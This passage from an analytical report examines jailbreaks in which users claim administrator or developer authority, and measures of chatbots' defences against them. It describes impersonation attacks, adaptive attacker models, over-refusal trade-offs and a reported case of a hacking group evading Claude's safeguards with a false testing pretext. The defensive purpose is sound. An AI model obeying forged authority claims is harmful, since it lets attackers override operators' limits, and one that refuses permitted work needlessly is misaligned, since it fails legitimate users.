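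Shen and colleagues then combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the November version still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Rewording the prompts restored part of their effect, which fits a safeguard that recognised familiar texts better than the technique behind them. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families. Their average success rate fell from 64.4% to 16.2%, but three prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

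A 2023 success rate for Developer Mode can therefore be accurate for one version of a model and badly wrong for the next. The November result also casts doubt on the idea that models learn to treat claims of access as false, because a model that rejects everything attached to a known prompt may do so without assessing the claim.

Most published rates are for a model reached through an API, while the public uses a finished product with further layers of protection. Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of one such layer by passing GPT-3.5's replies through OpenAI's moderation service, a safeguard classifier. The success rate of the most effective jailbreak prompt fell from 99.4% to 56.3%, but the average over all prompts fell only from 68.5% to 59.4%. Two safeguards from other developers reduced the average by three percentage points or less.

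The difference between the two reductions suggests that the classifier was best at catching openly harmful replies. In one case it missed, ChatGPT suggested slurs for the user to look for but did not explicitly attack anyone. A finished product may have stronger classifiers than these, a system prompt and account monitoring, so an API test can overstate what an ordinary user would get. It can also understate what users would get if an operator has added instructions that make the model more compliant.

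### What developers report about current models

By 2025, developers were reporting much lower rates. They publish many of these results in system cards, which report how a company tested a model and what it found. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and used automated graders to check whether the replies violated its policies. The test is named after StrongREJECT but uses the same graders as OpenAI's other tests of disallowed content. Subtracting OpenAI's scores from 100% gives the share of unsafe replies.

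| Type of request | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-5 thinking and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, while GPT-5 main and GPT-4o answer directly. The gap between the two types is much larger than the gap between each GPT-5 model and its predecessor. OpenAI says reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. The table is consistent with that explanation, but the models differ in other ways too.

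These rates are not comparable with the 27% that Yu and colleagues reported. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", so it may answer a risky question in general terms instead of refusing. OpenAI's graders accept such an answer if it contains nothing harmful, but Yu and colleagues would have counted it as a successful jailbreak. A model trained this way could therefore look worse by the older standard while giving less dangerous help.

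OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

Comparing the 41% with the GPT-5 results cannot show that OpenAI's models became far easier to jailbreak, because one test measures refusals on a specialised set of requests and the other measures unsafe replies across ordinary categories of harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also concentrated on protections around the model, including classifiers that use its internal activity to detect abuse. One of these protections could still have blocked a request that Sol failed to refuse. With Astra, the company put more effort into the model's own refusals.

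OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously, and it has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged this way. An outside tester's success rate with a jailbreak prompt may therefore depend partly on how OpenAI has assessed the tester.

OpenAI says in Astra's system card that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including in longer interactions. It bases this claim on its own tests and on internal and external attempts to break the model. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra gives safer replies to difficult requests from real use and human testers, and refuses fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals matters because a model can score well on jailbreak tests by refusing too much, as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did when it rejected simple sums.

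All of these are a company's claims about its own products, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in favourable results. They also cover jailbreaks in general. The GPT-5 card's description of its jailbreak test does not identify the prompts, and none of the Astra figures is specific to sudo-mode, superior-model or simulated-jailbreak prompts.

A low overall rate limits how often any one kind of prompt can have worked, but the limit depends on how common that kind was in the test. Suppose sudo-mode prompts made up 5% of the attempts to get help with non-violent crime from GPT-5 thinking. If all the unsafe replies, 0.5% of the total, came from those prompts, their success rate would be 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. If they made up half of the attempts, their success rate could be no higher than 1%.

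## Training models to disregard claimed authority

Developers can train a model to give a user's claim that administrator mode is on no more authority than the rest of the user's message. In published tests, this training makes models much harder to mislead. But it doesn't guarantee that a model will always obey roles with more authority than the user, so developers also use separate models to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

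### What the developers ask of their models

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who announces a developer mode still has only a user's authority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests to be more careful. A false identity matters only when the user wants something that an ordinary user could not have. If a user poses as the operator and asks for milder language, Claude can agree, since any user could ask for that.

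### How instruction-hierarchy training works

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode. On this view, users who told ChatGPT to enter kernel mode gained no extra authority, because the model already gave all text the same authority.

Their hierarchy had three ranks: system messages, user messages and tool outputs. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) describe the original method as training GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts, first with example answers and then with feedback on the model's own answers. The model learned to follow all the instructions when those at different ranks were compatible, and to answer as if the lower-ranking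 instruction were absent when they clashed.

OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Start with the set of all possible replies, *B*₀, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy role *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

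Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the developer message requires the word "kiwi". One reply can satisfy both, so both requirements apply. The user then asks for plain prose. Plain prose isn't valid JSON, so the model should ignore the user's request and produce JSON containing "kiwi". It should do the same if the user claims to be the system administrator, because the claim is still part of a user message, which ranks below the system message.

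Training has to make a model behave as though it carried out this calculation, although it does not. This requires many conversations with conflicting instructions, a reward for replies that obey the role with more authority, and a test on conflicts the model has not seen.

### OpenAI's IH-Challenge

IH-Challenge is a public training dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026. Guo and colleagues designed it to avoid three problems with earlier training. A model may break a system instruction because the task is too hard rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly. A second model that judges the replies can make mistakes and reward the wrong behaviour. The model being trained can also get a high reward by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

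They dealt with the first problem by keeping the tasks easy. A system message might forbid emoji or certain words, or tell the model to keep a four-digit PIN secret. Harder versions combine two to six such rules, or require the model to extract information from a message and report it in a strict format.

For the second problem, the researchers attached a short program to each task to check the reply. Finding a PIN in a text, for instance, requires no judgement. One of their examples shows how badly a language model used as a judge can handle even a simple case. A system message demanded JSON, and a lower-ranking message used an invented conversation to argue for plain text. The model being tested kept to JSON and explained why, but the judge still declared that the attacker had won.

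A language model wrote the tasks and their checking programs, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers discarded any task whose program did not separate the passing samples from the failing ones, then reviewed the rest by hand. Each finished task has a placeholder for the lower-ranking message.

During training, another model, which has had no safety training, fills the gap by writing a message that might make the trained model break the rule. It tries the message, sees whether the checking program reports a violation, and revises it. After a limited number of attempts, it must submit a final version. The model in training then answers that version several times, and the training process adjusts its weights to favour the replies that passed. The attacking model never changes, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them against a model that is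 steadily improving.

Solving the third problem required tasks in which refusal is wrong. In one, the system message says to keep a PIN secret, and the user asks for a made-up PIN to test some software. The attacking model rewords this harmless request to sound forbidden, and a refusal earns no reward.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. In the first four rows of the table, a higher score means the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction more often.

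| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 hierarchy tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The training helped the model resist users but had no measurable effect on conflicts between the two higher roles. Claims typed into a chat window come from users, so the first result is the relevant one.

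The human attackers were 127 remote workers in the United States, who could revise their attempts after seeing each reply. For each model and type of task, the researchers offered a prize of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, which the successful workers shared. Workers averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. Only about 0.4% of attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the workers made so many that they still succeeded on more than one task in ten.

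Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training data because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful. The trained model still became safer. With a safety policy in its system prompt, it gave unsafe replies to 0.7% of difficult requests, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5 Mini. Training on tasks such as guarding PINs and avoiding emoji had apparently generalized to following higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. The model became safer by following a written policy more faithfully, so the benefit depends on an operator or developer putting a good policy in the system prompt.

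### User text that poses as system instructions

One of the tests closely resembles a sudo-mode prompt. The attacker's text imitates a series of system instructions, claims authority over the real ones and orders the model to reveal a protected PIN. Guo and colleagues call this attack strategy "impersonation". They report that training significantly improved the model's resistance to it, even though they had excluded it from the training data.

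The attack is a stronger claim to authority than a casual announcement of administrator mode because it also imitates the format of privileged text. A program can check whether the attack succeeded by looking for the PIN in the reply. The improvement is therefore evidence about what the model discloses, not about whether it says it accepts the claimed authority.

The researchers also trained an attacker, a version of GPT-5 with its safety training removed, by rewarding it whenever it made the trained GPT-5 Mini break a rule. The attacker's success rate was low at first and rose during its training. GPT-5 Mini's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment shows that it still had weaknesses, though a developer could use the discovered attacks for another round of training.

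### The cost in unnecessary refusals

A model could avoid revealing a PIN by refusing every request that mentions one. To see whether training had produced this habit, Guo and colleagues changed tasks so that the system message allowed what the user wanted, for instance by saying that the PIN was not secret. After training, the model handled 100% of the IH-Challenge-type tasks correctly, up from 79%. On similar tasks from *Tensor Trust*, an online game in which players attack one another's prompts, the share fell from 91% to 90%.

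The first result is limited evidence because the training included tasks much like those in the test. But the researchers also trained a version without tasks that penalize refusal, and comparing the two versions shows the effect of those tasks.

| Average score | All tasks | Without the tasks that punish refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the higher role | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Answering permitted requests | 95.0% | 83.1% |
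| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on sensitive requests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

A developer who looked only at the first and third rows would choose the second version, which is slightly more secure and much less useful.

Even the full training lowered some scores. Results on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, on ordinary chat requests fell from 71% to 66%. A measure of whether users would like the style of its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

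### Making some violations count for more

Most hierarchy training treats all violations alike. Bolliger and Jäger argue that it is worse for text from a tool to override the platform's safety policy than to override a user's request, and they built that difference into the training of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used five ranks (platform policy, the developer's prompt, stored settings for each user, the user's message, and data from tools), so conflicts can occur between ten different pairs of ranks.

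Their method shows the model pairs of answers to the same conflict, one that obeys the higher rank and one that obeys the lower. Ordinary preference training pushes the model to favour the first. Bolliger and Jäger require it to do so by a larger margin in more serious cases. If the ranks run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, and rank *j* tries to override rank *i*, the margin is

0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*).

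This rule gives 0.3 × 3 × 4 = 3.6 for a user's message that tries to override platform policy, but only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 for tool data that tries to override a user. A simpler rule, used for comparison, counts only the distance between the ranks.

| Version of the model | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| All violations equal | 81.4% | 12.0% |
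| Margin from distance only | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Margin from distance and the higher instruction's rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| Distance only, with no rank signal on each token | 67.7% | 57.6% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates what the model learned about authority, because much of the gain came from learning to read the new markers the researchers had introduced to separate the ranks. With these markers, the untrained model produced an answer in only about half of the conflicts. When the researchers presented the same conflicts as plain text without markers, the untrained model resolved 66.0% correctly and the best-scoring version in the table resolved 79.3%.

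The last row concerns a learned signal that the researchers added to every token to identify its rank, in addition to marking where each message begins and ends. Without this signal, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that it could detect the boundaries between messages but could not tie each message to a rank, so it refused any prompt with that structure.

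A signal on each token also makes authority harder to fake. Text in a user's message carries the user's signal even if the user presents it as platform policy. The software works out the signal from the markers, so this protection holds only if users cannot insert the markers themselves. Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks designed against their method. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

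### More ranks, and ranks written in the text

Recent models score very well on simple tests with two ranks. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports more than 99% on tests such as resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. Their own benchmark is much harder, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

They also built three versions of their programming tasks, with six, eight and 12 ranks but the same number of instructions that the model had to satisfy. Accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest, depending on the model. The six-rank version contained no conflicts, so part of the fall comes from having any conflicts to resolve.

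GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with reasoning switched off to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting. But its results also depended on details that should not matter. Zhang and colleagues changed the notation for rank from an ordinal number, where 1 is highest, to a score, where the largest wins. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points, even though the order of the instructions stayed the same. Changing the scores slightly while preserving the order altered the outcome of 16.4% of its tasks.

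These results matter less for an ordinary chatbot than for software agents, which may take instructions from a company, a project's files, several colleagues and other agents at once. A handful of message roles is too few to rank all these sources, so Zhang and colleagues write each instruction's rank into the text. As they acknowledge, an attacker could then tag a malicious instruction with a high rank. Role labels avoid this problem, and finer ranks would bring it back unless the software removed or replaced any tags in untrusted text.

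### Asking the model to check itself

Reasoning models often identify a conflict when asked about it, even if they fail to act on it in conversation. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two safeguards that need no further training.

Their input monitor is a second copy of the model that reads the conversation while the first prepares its reply. It checks only whether the latest lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If it does, the system discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. Their output monitor checks the completed draft for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary. It can therefore catch cases where the model reasoned correctly but still broke the rule.

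The better monitor reduced violations by 81% to 99% on three models when tested against fixed conflicts over things like format and word count. Kariyappa and Suh then used another model as an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times after seeing the replies.

| | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay on ordinary requests | 17% | 48% |
| Fewer successful attacks on GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |
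| Fewer successful attacks on Gemma-4-31B | 56% | 49% |

In almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, the input monitor had detected the conflict and issued its warning, but the model broke the rule anyway. The output monitor more often missed the violation and accepted the draft. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, both monitors helped less, and a general reminder about the hierarchy made the model more vulnerable to these attacks. In the earlier tests with fixed safety conflicts, the monitor often approved refusals in which Claude quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect.

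A general reminder cannot point a model to a particular conflict, and the model may fail to act on even a specific warning. An operator who wants certainty that a code will not leak would do better to use an ordinary program to search the reply for the code, or to keep the code out of the conversation.

### Changing the calculation instead of the text

Zeng and colleagues' steering method strengthens the influence of the system prompt inside the model and weakens that of the user's message. One version needs only the role labels to find the two messages. Because the software supplies those labels, a false claim of access in the user's message would lose influence along with the rest of that message.

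That is also a weakness of the method, because the user's message normally contains the question. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 66.1% to 57.6% with this version. A gentler setting reduced the loss to about two percentage points. In a test of conflicting instructions, the gentler setting still raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 60.6%.

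Steering worked less well than the best training method on conflicts involving safety, such as attempts to hijack the model or extract its system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B resolved 15.2% of these conflicts correctly without help, up to 75.4% with steering and an added prompt, and 85.5% after training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 11.0%, 46.3% and 61.2%. Steering also lowered Llama's scores on the two kinds of safety task by 8.6 and 7.5 percentage points when the system and user instructions agreed.

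This method requires access to a model's internal calculations. A company that builds on GPT or Claude through an API lacks that access, so its main tool is the wording of the system prompt.

### Whether stricter system prompts help

An operator worried about fake administrator modes might add firmer safety instructions to the system prompt. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be refusing more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separated these two effects in 13 models using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions.

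They counted how often a model refused unsafe requests, the hit rate *H*, and how often it refused safe ones, the false-alarm rate *F*. Two quantities follow from these rates, where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Reluctance to refuse: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

When a model gets better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, its *d′* rises. If it only refuses more readily, its *c* falls and its *d′* stays the same.

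Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or obeying higher-ranking instructions. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version, and a third version that was explicit and included instructions for what the model should do when unsure. Average *c* fell from 0.506 with the vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones. Average *d′* rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

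Converted back into rates, these averages mean that the model refuses about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under a vague prompt, and about 80% of unsafe requests and 5.8% of safe ones under the most detailed prompt. The most detailed prompt therefore increases correct refusals by five percentage points, but also causes roughly one more refusal for every 80 safe requests. The added detail mostly makes the model more cautious, which may suit a chatbot that discusses chemistry but not a recipe website.

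Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusal than when it emphasised answering. This emphasis affected discrimination less, and less consistently, than it affected caution. The choice of model affected discrimination far more than any choice of prompt did.

Two features of the study limit how far an operator can rely on it. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models. They also counted only outright refusals as hits, so a response that declined the dangerous part of a request but offered safe help counted as a miss.

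The safety requests did not involve false claims of access either. Telling the model that no administrator mode exists gives it a specific fact about its situation, unlike a general call for caution. The instruction might therefore help the model distinguish real authority from false, but an operator would have to test it both on users who pretend to be administrators and on users who mention administrators for innocent reasons.

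### What safeguard classifiers add

Hierarchy training teaches a model to work out whose instructions to follow. A safeguard classifier can judge the content regardless of who gave the instructions. If a fake developer mode gets the chatbot to describe how to make a weapon, the user still has to get past the classifier, which fails for different reasons and wasn't the target of the false claim.

A classifier for harmful content catches only content that is unacceptable no matter who asks. If someone posing as an administrator persuades a recipe website's chatbot to say who won the 1998 World Cup, the classifier will not flag the answer, because it is harmless. A checking model can enforce the operator's own limits only if it is given those limits.

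Guo and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind. Given the whole conversation and the ranking of roles, it rated its confidence that the reply respected the ranking from 1 to 5. Adding it to the trained GPT-5 Mini reduced the share of tasks on which human attackers succeeded from 11.7% to 7.1% and slowed the progress of the adaptive attacking model. Against a fixed set of attacks, extra safeguards on the trained model helped little and reduced its general performance. Because such a monitor also reads the user's message, a persuasive claim of authority might mislead it too. A classifier that receives only the reply avoids this risk but has less context.

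Many safeguards sort text by type of harm, such as violence or fraud. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that these categories offer little help in a long conversation where each message looks harmless and the purpose emerges only at the end. They tested whether GPT-5 could recognise jailbreaks from the techniques users employed, with and without a description of their taxonomy.

GPT-5 recognised 60 (65.9%) of the 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had succeeded. With the taxonomy as a guide to what to look for, it recognised 71 (78.0%) but still missed 20. These rates don't measure false alarms. Someone who writes a novel about a hacker, or asks how the sudo command works, may use much of the same vocabulary as someone who wants to fool the chatbot, so an operator also needs to know the false alarm rate before letting a detector block conversations.

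### Whether the weakness is structural

Optimists can argue that more training could bring further progress, citing scores above 99% on simple hierarchy tests, the lower success of paid attackers and the improvement on forged system messages that the model had never seen in training. Bolliger and Jäger take the opposing view. They see a structural vulnerability because a model processes every token with the same built-in privilege, whatever its source.

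A model cannot verify a user's claim to be an administrator, but the user label gives it enough information to disregard the claim. People often summarise the second view as "text cannot be authenticated", which is only half right in this case. The approach is still weak because nothing forces the model to use the information in the label.

Training can make such failures rare, which is enough for many purposes. Someone who pastes an old Developer Mode prompt into a well-trained model will probably fail. But persistence makes an attacker more likely to succeed, as the paid attackers showed, whereas repeated attempts don't make sudo any more likely to accept an unlisted user.

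The structural view is therefore the better guide where a single failure would do serious harm. A car dealer whose chatbot can make binding offers should not rely on the chatbot to recognise everyone who falsely claims to be a manager. The dealer's own software can reject any price below a set minimum, whatever the customer has persuaded the chatbot to believe.

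## Real elevated access, and claims that could be true

When Developer Mode prompts spread in 2023, ChatGPT had no such mode. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered less restricted versions of their models to people whose identity and work they had checked, so a user who mentions such a version may be describing something real. Some users who claim a special status, such as nurses and security testers, are also telling the truth, and a chatbot that dismissed every such claim would fail them.

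### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards redirect some kinds of work to the company's Opus models. The redirected work includes biology research, penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

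By November, Anthropic had released version 5.2 of both, again built on a single model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers block, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A superior-model prompt therefore achieves little. A user who tells Fable to answer as Mythos is asking for the same underlying model. The classifiers still screen the conversation, because Anthropic sets them according to the user's access, not the name the chatbot is using.

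### Who qualifies, and what the companies check

Security professionals apply for looser limits through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, which the company introduced on 10 August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
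| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
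| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, with fewer refusals on more models and access to specialised ones |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team has to document its company's security programme, name its leader and show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

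Anthropic can still turn down a truthful applicant, because it also considers the laws an organisation operates under, the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be adults with a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Customer support cannot override a failed check, and signing a contract or buying a product does not guarantee access.

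### What approval changes

Approval lifts only some limits. Anthropic's programme adjusts safeguards for cybersecurity but not for biology. Biologists apply through a separate programme. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's Blue access reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Red access. An organisation with Red access still needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

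Approval for a lower tier may make little difference to how many of the riskiest requests a model answers. The news article *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test of advanced cybersecurity requests in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the version available through Blue answered about 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Blue is meant for defensive work, so a test of more ordinary defensive tasks might show a larger benefit.

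### Whether anything typed in a chat can change the limits

At both companies, approved access is turned on through settings, not by telling the chatbot about it. In a business account with Anthropic, an administrator has to assign the approved tier to a role or workspace. At OpenAI, an administrator enables Daybreak for a user or project, and in the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then turns on a switch that is off by default. Software that uses the models directly has to include the setting in its request, separately from the user's message.

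One documented control superficially resembles a sudo-mode prompt. In recent versions of Codex for the command line, an approved user can type "/daybreak" to turn on the mode. The command changes a setting in the program and, much like sudo itself, works only within access that has already been approved, in this case by OpenAI. OpenAI makes the same point about choosing a restricted model by name: "Selecting a model does not grant access."

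The wording of a request still matters within an approved tier, because OpenAI may block a request that it interprets as abusive or too ambiguous. A tester who explains the purpose of a task may avoid an unnecessary refusal, while one who announces a plan to extort somebody loses help that the tier would otherwise allow. The explanation affects how the safeguards treat that request, but it does not move the account to a higher tier.

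### One request with three different claims

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to help find out whether a Wi-Fi network's password is easy to guess. The network's owner might ask this, but so might someone who wants to use the network without permission. How the chatbot should respond depends on whether the system can verify any claim the user makes and whether that claim, if true, would justify the request.

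**The system can verify the claim.** A company's in-house security team has Red Team Access and asks the chatbot for help testing the office network. The access is attached to the team's workspace, so nobody has to persuade the chatbot of anything. The chatbot can help with the test.

Even here, Anthropic has checked only the company and its team, and the chatbot has no way to verify that this particular network belongs to the company. When in-house teams apply, they have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI also makes users responsible for testing only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. By default, Anthropic requires approved customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. A person who lies about the network may get help at first and lose the account later.

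**The system cannot verify the claim, but the claim would justify the request if true.** A volunteer with an ordinary account says that she looks after the network at a small charity. This is probably true, and if it is, she should get help, but an intruder could type the same sentence. A nurse who asks a public chatbot about the usual dose of a prescription medicine is in the same position.

The chatbot can give partial help by explaining how to replace a weak password, check which devices are connected and turn on stronger encryption in the router's settings. The volunteer can do all of this if she has the router's administrator login. The chatbot cannot check whether she has it, but the router does, so an intruder without the login gains little from the advice.

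**Some claims would not justify the request even if they were true.** A man says he is a building's landlord and asks a chatbot to help him guess the password to a tenant's Wi-Fi network. He may really own the building, but this gives him no right to use the tenant's network. The chatbot should decline even if he proves ownership.

A claim to be the chatbot's administrator also fails here, because running a chatbot doesn't give anyone a right to the tenant's network. The claim would be relevant if the user wanted to lift a limit the operator had set, such as the recipe website's restriction to cooking. But a real administrator wouldn't need to persuade the chatbot, because they could edit the system prompt.

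Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* similarly separates out activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Customers could not unlock these activities through the ordinary application process.

### The cost of believing too much or too little

The volunteer's claim is the difficult one, because any fixed response to it will be wrong for some users. Let *p* be the share of people making the claim who are honest, *B* the benefit of helping an honest person and *H* the harm from helping a dishonest one. Helping everybody who makes the claim is better than refusing them all when

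*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is four times the benefit, helping is justified only if at least 80% of the users are honest. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, more than 99.9% must be honest. The harm includes only what the chatbot adds, so it is small if a dishonest user could easily find the same answer elsewhere. An unverified claim may therefore be enough for a question about Wi-Fi or an ordinary medicine, but not for help with a weapon.

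Nobody knows *p* exactly, and it can change. Once people discover that a claim works, they can share it, as they did with DAN and Developer Mode, and the proportion of honest users falls. A developer therefore has to consider everyone who might type the claim, including people who copy it because it worked.

Believing a false claim can have serious consequences. A Chinese state-sponsored group called GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by falsely presenting its attacks as a cybersecurity firm's defensive testing, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). This claim was harder to dismiss than an announcement that administrator mode was on, because it could have justified at least some of the work if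 it had been true.

Too much skepticism also harms people, though less visibly. If the volunteer gives up, the charity's network keeps its weak password. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many professional defenders faced high refusal rates on leading models before OpenAI expanded Daybreak. Anthropic has also tried to reduce unnecessary blocks. In its early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are equally robust. If both claims hold up, most of the earlier blocks did little to prevent misuse.

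These errors can still happen with verification, but at a different stage. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described security researcher reports that OpenAI's programme rejected them even though its identity check had succeeded, while Anthropic's accepted them immediately. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has separately acknowledged a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply. A successful check also doesn't prove good intentions, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes its measures as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

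### Agents and text in the wrong position

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, such as by editing files or running commands. The software around the model, called a harness, collects text from many sources and determines where it goes in the conversation. If the harness puts text in the wrong place, that text may gain authority its writer never claimed.

An assistant can mistake someone else's words for its user's even when there is no attacker. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that came to involve others. They note that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for human input, and that an assistant may treat a third party's speech as its primary user's. If an assistant in a meeting room hears a visitor say that somebody should cancel Friday's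 delivery, it might take the remark as an instruction from its owner, even though the visitor hasn't pretended to be anyone else.

Outsiders can also exploit such errors. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that all six coding-agent harnesses tested could give text from an outside source a more trusted position than it should have.

Training a model to obey the instruction hierarchy does not fix this, because the model may follow the labels perfectly when the labels are wrong. The problem is closer to the sudo flaw of 2025 than to a user's false claim of administrator mode. Programmers can look for the faulty step in the harness and change it so that each piece of text keeps a record of its origin. Until they do, the operator needs protections that work even when the model trusts the wrong text.

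### Checks on actions

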